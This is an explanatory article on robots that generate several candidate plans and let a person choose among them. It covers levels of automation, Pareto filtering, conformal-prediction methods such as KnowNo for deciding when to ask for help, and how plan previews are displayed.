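# Human choice among candidate robot plans

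## What does it mean for a person to choose among a robot's plans?

In human choice among candidate plans, a robot works out several ways to do a task, shows them to a person, and moves only after the person has picked one. This falls between remote control, where a person steers every movement, and full autonomy, where the robot acts without consulting anyone. Each complete proposal is called a candidate plan, and the person's pick is called a selection.

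Someone asks a robot arm on a wheeled base to fetch a bottle that stands behind a row of glasses on a shelf. The robot's software finds three plans. The arm can reach over the glasses, which is quick, but the gripper passes just above the rims. It can move the glasses out of the way first, which takes longer and means handling every one of them. Or the robot can drive round and approach from the left, where the glasses do not block the bottle, but this needs clear floor. A screen shows all three plans while the arm stays still. The person taps one of them, or taps "none of these", which either leaves the robot stopped or sends it back to look for other plans. A large part of the reason for asking the person is that none of the plans is plainly the best.

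### The parts of the robot

The three plans are different kinds of things, and the differences matter later, so it helps to look at the parts of the robot's software separately.

A mission plan is a list of steps. *Integrating AI Planning for Telepresence with Time Delays* (Johnston and Rabe, 2006) describes a planning assistant for Robonaut, a humanoid robot that NASA's Johnson Space Center developed for work in space. The planner has five primitive operations: pick up a handrail, move the arm over a storage box, drop the rail into the box, set the rail down somewhere else, and push a button. Given the goal "put this rail in the box", it returns the first three in order and specifies which arm and which rail to use. In the shelf example, the plan to move the glasses first has more steps than the plan to reach over them.

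The list doesn't specify where the elbow goes. A motion plan does, because it gives the arm's path through space. With timing added, it becomes a trajectory. One mission plan can have many motion plans under it, since an arm can pass over a glass in many ways. *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012) describes a system that splits the motion for a grasp in two. The motion planner first finds a collision-free route to a point 10 cm short of the final grasp, and then the gripper moves the remaining distance. During those last 10 cm, the software still keeps the arm clear of obstacles but lets the gripper collide with them, because in a cluttered pile it may have to push things aside. That rule is sensible for soup cans, but a person choosing a plan for a shelf of wine glasses would want to know about it.

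Below the motion plan sits the low-level controller, which turns a desired position into motor commands many times a second. When an operator steers the gripper directly in Leeper and colleagues' system, a new target pose reaches the controller 30 times a second. The controller compares the target with the gripper's actual pose and computes the force and torque, *f*, that would pull the gripper towards the target. It then converts these into torques at the joints:

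τ = Jᵀ*f*

Here J, the Jacobian, is the matrix that relates the speeds of the joints to the speed of the gripper. The formula has no term for a glass, so a controller of this kind pulls the gripper towards its target even if a glass is in the way. Avoiding glasses therefore depends on the plan, the person, or a separate safety layer (a controller or device that limits or stops motion regardless of what the planner and the person decided).

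Many newer robots replace some of this with a learned policy, usually a neural network that engineers have trained on demonstrations or by trial and error. It takes in the current camera image and joint positions and outputs the next small movement or a short run of movements. A policy can fetch the bottle without ever having a complete plan, because it computes its movements as it goes. To let a person compare its behaviour with other options beforehand, designers have to run the policy in advance with a model that predicts the results of its movements.

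The previews that a person looks at before choosing a plan come from a world model, which predicts what an action will lead to. A world model can be simple. *Involving the Human User in the Control Architecture of an Autonomous Agent* (Micalizio, Nuzzolo and colleagues, 2010) describes a system for a robot that builds a toy bridge, in which the model is a hand-written table of preconditions and effects. To load a brick, the robot must be at the same depot as the brick and the brick must be undamaged; afterwards the brick is on board. Other world models are neural networks that predict future images or states. Both kinds can be wrong. If the model represents the glasses on a table as three centimetres shorter than they are, a plan to reach over them will look fine on the screen even though the robot might hit them.

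### How selection differs from approval, veto and steering

The usual vocabulary for dividing decisions between people and machines goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators. People at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not, and according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later textbook, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter that idea. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, restated the scale, and Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, sets out its ten levels in the later form. Applied to the shelf, they look like this:

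| Level | What the machine does | At the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The person steers the arm to the bottle |
| 2 | Offers the full set of alternatives | The screen lists every plan the software found |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows the three plans |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen shows only "drive round" |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The person presses "yes" and the robot drives round |
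| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The robot drives round in ten seconds unless the person presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The robot fetches the bottle and reports the route it took |
| 8–9 | Acts, and reports only on request (8) or when it decides to (9) | The person may never learn which route the robot took |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | The person has no say |

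Selection belongs somewhere around level 3, though the fit is poor. Level 3 specifies how many options the person sees but not who carries out the chosen one. At level 5, the machine carries out the action but suggests only one option. The robot at the shelf narrows the options as at level 3 and then executes as at level 5, and no line of the table describes that combination. The taxonomy in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes it better because it separates four functions: monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one, and implementing it. At the shelf, the robot generates the options and implements the chosen one, the person selects, and the designers still have to decide who monitors.

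Micalizio and colleagues argue that choosing among several plans differs substantially from approving a single one. A user who sees only one plan, even an optimal one, may regard it as a decision the machine has already made. Several plans let the user picture different outcomes and weigh them by their own standards. Their planner therefore returns every plan that reaches the goal in the minimum number of actions, *k*. If only one such plan exists, it also looks for longer ones of up to *k* + δ actions, where δ is the number of extra actions the user is willing to accept. This is a design argument with no measurements to support it, but it seems right as far as it goes, because a yes-or-no question gives a person nothing to compare the proposal with. However, their published procedure consults the person only if the planner finds more than one plan, so the robot carries out a single recovery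 plan without asking.

With a timed veto (level 6), silence in effect counts as agreement, even if the person has left the room. Micalizio and colleagues let the designer choose between two rules for an unanswered question. Under "management by consent" the robot waits indefinitely. Under "management by exception" it waits for a fixed interval and then takes the safest course it can find, for example by treating a doubtful brick as unusable. For the arm at the shelf, the safest course is presumably to stay where it is. A menu that runs a default plan when time runs out is a timed veto, however many plans it displays.

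At the other end of the scale is teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot from a distance. Leeper and colleagues distinguish three models of remote operation. Under direct control the person commands the motion and the machine adds no intelligence. Under shared control the robot handles some aspects of the task while the person still controls the low-level motion. Under supervisory control the person issues a command and the robot carries it out by itself. They built four ways of grasping an object that run across this range:

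- The operator drags the real gripper around by means of on-screen rings and arrows.
- The operator places a virtual gripper at a waypoint, and the real one moves there in a straight line once the operator accepts.
- The operator sets only the final grasp, and the robot plans the route to it.
- The operator clicks near an object, the robot computes several possible grasps and displays them as icons, and the operator picks one.

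Only the last involves selection, and not purely, since the operator can adjust the suggested grasp before confirming it. The third is unusual because the operator proposes the grasp and the software can reject it. If the software finds no collision-free way to reach the grasp, the virtual gripper turns red and the operator cannot confirm it.

A planner can also be limited to giving advice. Johnston and Rabe's assistant is a pure case of level 4 because it suggests one task list and has no power to act on it. The supervisor, who commands Robonaut with equipment such as a data glove, is free to depart from the list. The assistant notifies the supervisor when the list no longer fits the situation but, on a principle of "no surprises" for the human, computes a new one only on request.

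Intervention during motion is not a separate level. A person who stops the arm halfway to the bottle is reacting to its current motion, whereas a person who selects a plan relies on a forecast of what the arm will do. The two work well together, and a robot that offers a choice of plans still needs a stop button.

Critics complained that the scale gives no guidance on how to design a system, and *Modeling Human–System Interaction* replies that Sheridan and Verplank never intended it to. Cummings reads the scale as mostly about who has the authority to make the final decision. That is useful to settle, but it leaves out what the job is like for the person who decides. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes human activity as well as replacing some of it, and selecting plans changes the operator's work in this way. An operator who steers a robot arm watches the gripper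 and corrects it. An operator who selects a plan compares several predictions and has to judge whether to believe them, which someone skilled at steering may not do well.

### Where people choose among plans

Remote grasping is the most direct case. In Leeper and colleagues' study, operators sat at a desktop computer without a direct view of the robot, and picking a suggested grasp spared them most of the steering. One person cannot steer several unmanned vehicles by hand at once, so software can draw up routes or ways to divide the work, and the operator chooses among them.

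Assistive arms serve people who cannot easily operate a joystick with many axes. Choosing from a menu is much easier for them, and Leeper and colleagues note that an interface that needs only a cursor also works with a head tracker. Driverless cars are the best-known commercial example of a similar arrangement. Companies such as Waymo keep remote staff whom a car can contact when its software cannot determine what to do. In each of these settings, the robot can easily compute another plan, but the person's attention or physical ability to give commands is limited.

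### Choice as preference and choice as check

A person's pick can do two different jobs. It can tell the robot what the person wants, and it can catch a bad plan.

Suppose first that all three plans at the shelf are sound: the arm will clear the glasses, shift them without breaking any, or go around to the left without trouble. None of these choices would be a mistake. The person may be in a hurry, or may hate the idea of a robot touching the glasses. The robot could not have computed which plan to use, because that depends on facts about the person. Even the most automated method that Leeper and colleagues describe has this limit. Their software can separate the objects in a pile and compute a grasp for each, but it cannot determine which object the user wants.

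In a fuller example, the bridge-building robot discovers that a medium-sized brick is flawed. It has two recovery plans: fetch an identical brick from a distant depot, or stack two small bricks from a nearby one. Both plans reach the goal, according to the planner. The user decides whether a long trip is worse than an extra joint in the pillar.

Suppose that reaching over would clip the tallest glass. One of the three choices is then an error, and the person's job is to avoid it. The argument for giving people this job is that planners leave things out. Cummings calls optimisation algorithms brittle because they account only for variables that designers identified in advance and could quantify. An automated route planner will usually find the quickest route, but an accident or bad weather missing from its data can make that route slow or impassable. Micalizio and colleagues likewise expect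 the user to draw on knowledge of the surroundings that the robot does not fully have. For example, the person at the shelf may know that someone has just mopped the floor on the left.

A person who taps a plan on the screen may be rejecting an unsafe alternative or expressing a preference, and an observer cannot tell which. Someone who picks "drive round" may have noticed that the arm would hit a glass, or may just like the glasses where they are. A designer who later treats that tap as evidence that the reaching plan was unsafe, or as a matter of taste, could be badly wrong.

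The menu also has to serve the two jobs differently. To express a preference, a person needs plans that differ in some respect they care about. To catch a fault, they need to be able to see it, either in the preview or from their own knowledge of the room, and have a way to act on it. Comparing plans helps if only one is faulty, but not if all three share the fault, for example because the robot has picked out the vinegar instead of the wine, or because its depth camera has missed a glass, as depth cameras often do with transparent objects. Even a careful choice can then send the arm into the glass, unless the menu includes "none of these". Micalizio and colleagues' procedure takes the person's answer as a position in the list of plans, with no value for "none".

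## How does a robot produce candidate plans and decide which to show?

Software first generates candidate plans, and a filter then selects which of them, if any, to show the person at the screen. The person can't choose a good plan if the generator misses it or the filter removes it.

How a robot generates candidates depends on the kind of plan. For routes, a planner searches a map and scores each path. For lists of steps, it can search through combinations of known actions, though many researchers now have a language model write the steps instead. With a learned policy, the robot can run the policy several times in a world model and treat each run as a candidate.

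### Paths that trade one goal for another

Someone who sends a robot across a room usually has several conflicting goals. *Intent-based Robotic Path-Replanning* (Shaikh and Goodrich, 2019) describes a robot that must cross ground where enemies might see it. The software scores every path on three measures, and lower is better on each. The first is the path's length. The second estimates how exposed the robot is, from its distance to each enemy and its visibility to all of them. The third adds up, point by point along the path, one divided by the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a path close to obstacles scores badly. The person refers to these measures as "quickly", "stealthily" and "safely".

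One path dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The software removes every dominated path, and the remaining ones form the Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse. By picking a path from the front, the person chooses a trade-off without having to work out how many metres of detour a little extra clearance is worth.

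The person can also state the trade-off first. The costs come in different units, so the software turns each cost *c* into a payoff *p* = −*c* and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

O = (*p* − *p*min) / (*p*max − *p*min)

Three weights that add up to one represent what the person wants, and the software returns the path whose payoff vector is closest in direction to the weight vector.

A common shortcut is to multiply each payoff by a weight, add them up and take the path with the highest total. This can miss good plans. For example, three paths might have payoffs for speed and clearance of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). None dominates another, so all three are on the front. But with weights *w* and 1 − *w*, the balanced path always scores 0.4, while the better of the other two scores at least 0.5. No weights will return the balanced path, which is probably the one many people would want.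 Shaikh and Goodrich assume that the front is convex, which rules out this case, but the front isn't guaranteed to be convex for a cluttered shelf.

The Pareto front depends on which objectives the designer chose. Suppose that reaching over the glasses takes 8 seconds with 1 cm of clearance, driving round takes 25 seconds with 10 cm, and moving the glasses first takes 40 seconds with 5 cm. Driving round is faster and leaves more clearance than moving the glasses, so it dominates that plan, and the filter removes it. But a person who knows that the floor on the left is wet would have picked the plan to move the glasses. Adding "keeps off the floor" as an objective would preserve that plan, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand. It therefore seems wise to keep a dominated plan among the options shown if it works differently from the others.

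### Making the plans differ

A planner that looks for several good plans tends to return slight variations of the same plan. For example, if the robot has to move three glasses before it can reach the bottle, it can move them in six orders, all equally long. Micalizio and colleagues' planner keeps every shortest plan, so it would include all six in the menu.

Designers can prevent this by giving the planner a measure of distance between plans and having it reject any new plan too close to one it already has. For lists of steps, a simple measure is the share of steps that two plans do not have in common. The six orders contain identical steps, so their distance is zero and the planner keeps only one. Another method adds a penalty to every action in the first plan and then searches again, so that the planner favours different actions. With either method, the person may see a plan that is worse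 than the one it replaced. This is usually acceptable, because a near-copy would give them nothing to decide.

A robot can compare routes with a geometric test. Two paths belong to the same homotopy class if you can bend one into the other without passing through an obstacle. On a floor plan, two routes that pass a table on the left are in the same class, even if one wobbles, and a route that passes it on the right is in another. Shaikh and Goodrich keep a planner running in the background while the robot moves, and one of the events that prompts the robot to consult the person is finding a new path in a different class from the current one.

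The test is less useful for the path of a gripper. In three dimensions, a path to the left of a glass can slide up, over the rim and down the other side without touching it, so paths to the left of, over and to the right of the glass all belong to the same class, even though a person would see three very different plans. For an arm near fragile objects, it makes more sense to compare plans by which objects the arm touches and how close it comes to the rest.

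### Options from language models and learned policies

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a language-model planner built by researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind that produces a multiple-choice question at every step. The language model receives a text description of the scene, the person's instruction and a few examples of options for other scenes. It then writes four possible next steps that differ in meaning. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. In a second prompt, the model must answer with the letter of the correct option. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that option.

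The robot scores each option by its letter because the probability of a full sentence is a poor score. A language model computes that probability by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words, so each extra word lowers it and puts longer options at a disadvantage. Ren and colleagues tested both methods on instructions with vague quantities, such as "a few blocks", where the options vary a good deal in length. The robot asked for help in 79% of cases when it used letters and in every case when it used sentence probabilities.

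A learned policy produces candidate plans as movements instead of sentences. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, use a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into movements and so produces a different one on each run. Each run yields only a short burst of motion, usually too short to show where the arm is heading. They therefore add a world model, which predicts the camera image that would follow each burst. The policy takes that predicted image as its next input, and the two models alternate until the sequence is long enough to judge. They generate ten of these sequences in parallel.

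A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then describes each imagined sequence in words, for example as inserting a block into the back right hole. The software groups samples with the same description and keeps one from each group at random, so ten samples can leave only one or two options. The robot has to save the sampled movements because running the policy again would produce different ones.

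### Why more options may add no variety

Suppose each sampled plan has a 0.4 chance of being acceptable. If four samples succeed or fail independently, all four fail with probability 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13, so the set contains at least one acceptable plan with probability 0.87. If the samples always succeed or fail together, that probability stays at 0.4 no matter how many are drawn.

Each run of a policy uses fresh random numbers, but every run starts from the same camera image and uses the same trained network, so the runs may succeed or fail together. A designer who measures only the average success rate in the laboratory can therefore overestimate how often a menu of plans will include a good one. If a policy succeeds on 40% of runs in every scene, the chance that four runs include a good one is 1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.87. If it instead succeeds on 80% of runs in half the scenes and never in the other half,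 its average is still 40%, but the chance falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.50.

Language-model options have the same weakness. Prompting for options that differ in meaning removes duplicates, but every option still relies on the same text description of the scene. If the object detector missed the plastic bowl, all four options could propose putting the metal bowl in the microwave. A designer learns almost nothing from the number of options, and a better test is to check in how many scenes the set contains a plan that somebody would accept.

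### When KnowNo acts and when it asks

KnowNo's filter has two jobs: to drop unlikely options and to decide whether to consult a person at all. A designer could simply pick a cut-off, say 50% confidence, but language models are often confident and wrong, so the number would have no clear meaning. Ren and colleagues set the cut-off with conformal prediction, a statistical method that measures how the model's confidence behaved on past examples and picks a threshold accordingly. In the simplest case, with one decision and one correct option, it works as follows:

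1. Collect *N* example scenes with instructions, have the language model write and score the options for each, and have a person mark the correct one.
2. For each example, compute a calibration score κ = 1 − *f*, where *f* is the confidence that the model gave to the correct option. A high score means that the model thought little of the right answer.
3. Choose an allowed error ε. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the quantile, *q*.
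4. In a new scene, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − *q*. These options form the prediction set.
5. If the set contains exactly one option, carry it out. Otherwise stop and ask the person.

For example, if nine examples have the scores 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80, and the allowed error is 0.2, the position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth score is 0.60, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.60 = 0.40. If the model gives 0.48 to "drive round" and 0.42 to "reach over", both options pass and the robot asks. If one option has 0.85, only that option passes and the robot acts.

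A new scene of the same kind as the nine examples also has a score, but nobody knows it because nobody has marked the correct option. Its score is equally likely to land in any of the ten places in the combined ranking. In eight of those places, the score is no higher than 0.60, so the correct option has at least 0.40 confidence and is included in the set. The set therefore contains the correct option with probability at least 0.8. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a bad model leads to larger sets and more questions.

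The allowed error also controls how often the robot asks. At ε = 0.1, the position is 9, the quantile is 0.80 and the cut-off drops to 0.20, so the robot would now ask when its confidences are 0.70 and 0.25. At ε = 0.05, the position is 10, but there are only nine scores. Nine examples are too few to support a 95% guarantee, so the robot must keep every option every time to be safe.

Nine examples are really too few for 80% coverage as well, because that figure is an average over all the sets of nine that someone might have collected. For any particular set, the formula that Ren and colleagues use implies a 1% risk that the true coverage is below about 46%. They use 400 examples and tighten the cut-off so that the risk of coverage falling below the promised level is 1%. With 400 examples, they can promise 85% coverage by setting the cut-off for only about 89%. Marking the examples took them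 about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps.

### Proposition 1 and its assumptions

Proposition 1 in *Robots That Ask For Help* connects the prediction set's coverage to whether the robot does the right thing, which is what the user cares about. It applies to a robot that plans once, acts if the set has a single member and otherwise asks for help. With probability 1 − δ over the choice of calibration examples, this robot completes at least a share 1 − ε of new tasks of the same kind. Here δ is the risk of an unlucky calibration set, which is 1%. If the model's confidences also match the true probabilities, no other scheme with the same success rate has smaller sets on average.

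The proof is short. If the set contains only the correct option, the robot carries it out. If it also contains other options, the person picks the correct one. The robot therefore fails only if the correct option is missing, which happens at most a fraction ε of the time.

The second of those three cases assumes that the person always answers correctly, so mistaken picks can push the actual rate below the promised one. The proof also assumes that the person halts the robot if no displayed option is right, and supplies the correct step if the right answer is "an option not listed here". Ren and colleagues further assume that the text description covers everything relevant in the scene and that the robot can execute whatever step it chooses. New scenes must also come from the same mix as the calibration examples, which is hard to ensure when a robot moves from one kitchen to another.

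The guarantee is also an average over scenes, with every failure weighted equally. Proposition 1 would still hold if a robot with an allowed error of 15% got every easy request right and made all of its mistakes with metal bowls and microwaves, as long as such scenes were rare enough.

### Tasks with several steps

Most household tasks take more than one decision. If each of five decisions is right 85% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds only 44% of the time. On a real robot, errors aren't independent, because a mistake at one step changes what the robot sees at the next. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample showing that confidence can be well calibrated at each step but not over the whole run.

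KnowNo avoids the problem by treating a complete task as one calibration example. Suppose the model gave the correct steps of a three-step task confidences of 0.90, 0.55 and 0.80. The lowest is 0.55, so the task gets the score 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The quantile of these whole-task scores gives a single cut-off, which the robot applies at each step. All the correct steps meet the cut-off exactly when the one with the lowest confidence does, so the sets together contain the full correct sequence with probability at least 1 − ε. Because the lowest-confidence step decides each example's score, the cut-off is lower and the robot asks more often, including at easy steps.

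When several options are acceptable, KnowNo scores each example by the acceptable option in which the model had most confidence, and guarantees only that the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option. In one kitchen scene, someone asked for something to drink, and any of the three drinks on the counter would have done. The set contained only the bottled tea, so the robot would have fetched tea without asking, giving no choice to a person who preferred Pepsi. In another scene, the robot was told to put the soda in the drawer, but not which of the two drawers to use. The set contained only the top drawer, which happened to be right, and Ren and colleagues attribute this result to the model's bias towards top drawers.

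For tasks with several steps and several acceptable options, the proof also assumes that the person chooses the acceptable option the model ranked highest, so Ren and colleagues present the options in ranked order. If the person chooses a lower-ranked acceptable option, the guarantee no longer applies. KnowNo is good at finding out what an ambiguous instruction meant, but without changes it is poorly suited to offering people a choice among equally sound plans.

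### KnowNo's results

Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo and rival methods on a simulated arm that moves blocks and bowls on a table, running 200 trials for each method and type of ambiguity. With an allowed error of 15%, KnowNo stayed closer overall to the target success rate than any rival. The robot asked for help in 18% of cases when the instruction used an unusual name for an object, such as "receptacle" for a bowl, in 69% when a direction was vague, and in 79% when a number was vague.

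The next tests of KnowNo used two real robots. One sorted toy food onto two plates according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which were given to the language model. The other worked in an office kitchen, with instructions that ranged from "bring me a Coke" to requests that were ambiguous or possibly unsafe. The main alternative, Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a target, without calibration. For a fair comparison, its target was tuned so that it planned as well as KnowNo.

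| Task | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Ask rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food (target 75%) | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen (target 85%) | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Asking clearly helps, and calibration lowers the ask rate by 14 percentage points in both tasks. The rates are still high, with at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. The instructions were deliberately ambiguous and were given to PaLM 2, a language model from 2023, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would need help with ordinary requests. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model that was biased towards the letters D and E, KnowNo still reached 87% correct plans, by asking in 86% of cases.

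In the kitchen, the robot completed fewer tasks than it planned correctly. Its movement skills succeeded only about 86% of the time, so a correct plan often ended in a failed grasp or a similar error. Task success fell to 76%, well under the 85% target. This doesn't contradict Proposition 1, which assumes reliable execution.

### Plans the robot can actually carry out

Yuan and colleagues drop the assumption that the robot can execute any plan. In their system, Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, the options are descriptions of what the policy's own samples would do, so the menu contains no action that the policy didn't produce. The software adds "none of the above" as a further option and calibrates the scores over whole tasks, much as KnowNo does. What happens next depends on the prediction set:

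- If it contains a single sampled action, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains more than one option, the robot asks a question in plain language, rewrites the instruction to include the answer and scores the options again.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and correct its movements by remote control. A small additional network learns from the corrections.

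A model that simply compares the options with the instruction can give too little probability to "none of the above". Suppose someone says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten samples put it in the right-hand hole. The model picks that hole, since most people are right-handed and no sample uses a different one. Yuan and colleagues instead have the model list what the person might mean, estimate the probability of each meaning, and judge the options under each one. If it gives left-handedness a probability of 0.1, about that much probability moves to "none of the above", because no sample would suit a left-handed person.

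They also changed the calibration score. KnowNo uses the acceptable option with the highest confidence, but they use the one with the lowest, so the guarantee covers a set that contains all the acceptable options. In the drinks example, the robot would then ask which drink the person wants. This rule is better for a robot that is meant to offer a choice, though it makes the sets larger.

The tests included a simulated task and two tasks for a robot arm: putting a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes. In the cup task with ambiguous instructions, an earlier method with an uncalibrated model raised success by 15 percentage points over the bare policy. Calibrated questions added another 15 points, and training on the corrections added 15 more. The final success rate was 85% across ambiguous and clear instructions. Each category had only 20 trials, so 15 points is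 three trials, and the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

People also had to steer less. In the cup task, they controlled the robot for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will and 16% when disagreement among several copies of the policy triggered a request for help. In the block task, the figures were 5%, 6% and 26%. These counts treat a question as one step of intervention, which understates the effort if the person has to stop what they are doing to answer.

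Unlike KnowNo's guarantee, this one covers choosing the right action or the right kind of help, so a robot that correctly reports that it cannot insert the block has met the standard even though the task is unfinished. Yuan and colleagues also make a new assumption, that the world model's predictions match what would really happen and that the descriptions of those predictions are complete and correct. Success fell somewhat short in the block task and in simulation, and they attribute this to the world model's difficulty with precise contact.

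### What "none of these" should do

The option to reject every candidate takes two forms in these systems. In KnowNo, "an option not listed here" means that there may be a right step that the language model did not list. In Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering, "none of the above" means that no movement the robot sampled does the job. Neither fully meets a person's need to reject all the plans, because the model scores the option like any other and the filter can remove it before the person sees the menu.

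The menu should therefore include a "none of these" button, however confident the model is. Proposition 1 in effect relies on this option, because the person in the proof halts the robot if the correct option is missing from the set. The button can't help when the prediction set contains a single wrong option, because the robot then acts without showing a menu.

Someone also has to decide what the robot does after a person rejects all the plans. Drawing more samples often doesn't help. Suppose a policy succeeds on 80% of runs in half the scenes and never in the rest. If the person rejects four samples because all of them would fail, the probability that this is a scene where the policy always fails rises from 0.5 to 1 / (1 + 0.2⁴) ≈ 0.998. Four more samples would almost certainly waste the person's time. A useful replan changes something, such as the camera position, the planner or the objectives.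 If that isn't possible, the robot should stay still and let somebody take over.

### Asking less often

A robot that asks a question at two out of three steps is tiring to work with. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces the number of questions by taking the filter into account when training the language model. Ordinary training rewards the model for confidence in the correct action. *CoFineLLM* adds a penalty that applies only when the prediction set contains both the correct action and its strongest rival. The penalty grows with how far the rival's confidence exceeds the cut-off. Since training changes the model's confidences, the software recomputes the cut-off at regular intervals.

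The experiments used a small language model that moves an agent around a simulated grid with keys, balls, boxes and doors. With a target of 95%, the untrained model needed help at every step. Ordinary training lowered the ask rate to 12.7%, and adding the penalty lowered it to 9.7%. The penalty also raised the share of missions completed without any questions from 41.2% to 49.8%. Its effect on the ask rate was proportionally larger at a target of 85%, where the rate fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, and smaller at 96%, where it fell from 14.4% to 13.3%. On a smaller grid with different objects, which the calibration examples did not cover, the penalty lowered the ask rate from 11.7% to 6% and coverage stayed above 95%, which is encouraging, though no theorem guarantees it.

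Most of the improvement came from ordinary training. The extra penalty also carries a risk, which the earlier worked example illustrates. The two options there had confidences of 0.48 and 0.42, and the cut-off was 0.40. If the option at 0.48 is the marked answer, training lowers the other option's confidence, and a drop of just over 0.02 leaves only one option above the cut-off, so the robot acts instead of asking. This is an improvement in the grid world, where the training data mark one correct move at each step, but at the shelf, another person might have preferred the second option, and the model would have learned not to offer it.

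*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) measured the trade-off between questions and success more directly. Its agents follow written directions through scans of real buildings, choosing at each step which viewpoint to move to or whether to stop. Calibrating on individual steps produced sets of candidate moves that were too small. With a target of 90%, one navigation policy's sets contained the correct move at only 85.4% of steps. ENCP instead scores each route by its worst step, similar to KnowNo's multi-step method, and loosens the cut-off at steps where the policy is unsure. The same policy's sets then contained the correct move at 96.5% of steps, but their average size grew from 2.6 moves to 6.7.

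They then let the agent ask for help whenever the set exceeded a chosen size:

| When the agent asks | Ask rate | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 71.2% |
| More than 15 options in the set | 6.4% | 76.9% |
| More than 8 options | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| More than 1 option | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The returns from asking more often diminish quickly. From the second row to the third, the ask rate rises 26 points and success rises 14. Raising the ask rate another 36 points adds fewer than 8 points of success. A designer might well stop at asking about around a third of decisions if a missed turn does little harm and interruptions are disruptive.

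However, no person took part. Whenever the agent asked for help, the simulator, which had full knowledge of the building and the goal, supplied the correct move, so the success figures are best read as an upper limit for help from people. Feliren and colleagues also compared set sizes on the same routes they used to report results, so their table is not a reliable basis for choosing a set size in a new building. Their coverage guarantee does not extend to the assisted routes, because each correction changes what the agent sees afterwards. Even without help, the guarantee weakened in unfamiliar buildings, where only one of six combinations of policy and dataset reached its target for whole routes.

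ENCP and KnowNo also treat an empty set differently. If no option clears the cut-off, ENCP adds the policy's highest-ranked move to the set, and the agent acts on it. Under KnowNo's rule, the robot asks for help unless the set has exactly one member, which is much safer when a robot arm is working among glasses.

Set size works well as a warning in these experiments, but a set large enough to trigger the warning can be useless to a person choosing from it. Under the middle settings in the table, a person would have to choose among at least nine viewpoints, or at least sixteen, with little to tell them apart. The robot could show only the top few, but the guarantee that the correct move is included applies only to the whole set.

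## How should the plans be displayed, and how well do people choose?

Once the filter has left a few candidate plans, the robot has to show them to the person who will choose. Different kinds of preview reveal different faults, so the display partly determines which mistakes a person can catch.

### What each kind of preview leaves out

The simplest preview is a line of text. A screen at the shelf could list "reach over the glasses", "move the glasses first" and "drive round to the left", much as KnowNo words its options. Text conveys the order of the steps well, and the robot can read it aloud to someone who can't look at a screen. But it contains almost no geometry. "Reach over the glasses" could mean clearing the rims by 10 cm or by 1 cm. The wording also depends on the software's labels for the objects. If the software has mislabelled the vinegar as wine, the option will still be "fetch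 the wine".

The software can instead draw each path as a numbered line on the camera image, and the person picks a number. Because the background is a real picture of the shelf, the person may notice a glass that the depth camera missed and see that path 2 runs through it. The weakness of this display is depth. In a simple camera model, a point *X* metres to the side of the camera's line of sight and *Z* metres in front of it appears at a distance *u* from the centre of the image:

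*u* = *fX* / *Z*

Here *f* is the focal length in pixels. Doubling both *X* and *Z* gives the same *u*, so a line that seems to cross a glass may pass well in front of or behind it. Small gaps are also hard to see. With *f* = 600 pixels and a glass 1 m away, a gap of 1 cm takes up 6 pixels, which may be no more than the thickness of the line. The line usually follows only the gripper, so it doesn't show the person where the elbow will go.

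An animated ghost robot, a copy that goes through the whole motion on the screen while the real robot stays still, does show the elbow. Pérez-D'Arpino, Khurshid and Shah (2020) tested an interface of this kind in *Experimental Assessment of Human-Robot Teaming for Multi-Step Remote Manipulation with Expert Operators*. The operator can replay the animation any number of times inside a 3D picture built from the robot's sensor data. A glass that the sensors missed won't appear in that picture. Augmented reality avoids this problem by drawing the ghost over the real shelf, on a headset or tablet, but the device then needs an accurate estimate of its position and orientation relative to the robot. A 1° error in orientation puts the ghost 3.5 cm out of place at a distance of 2 m, more than three times the 1 cm gap.

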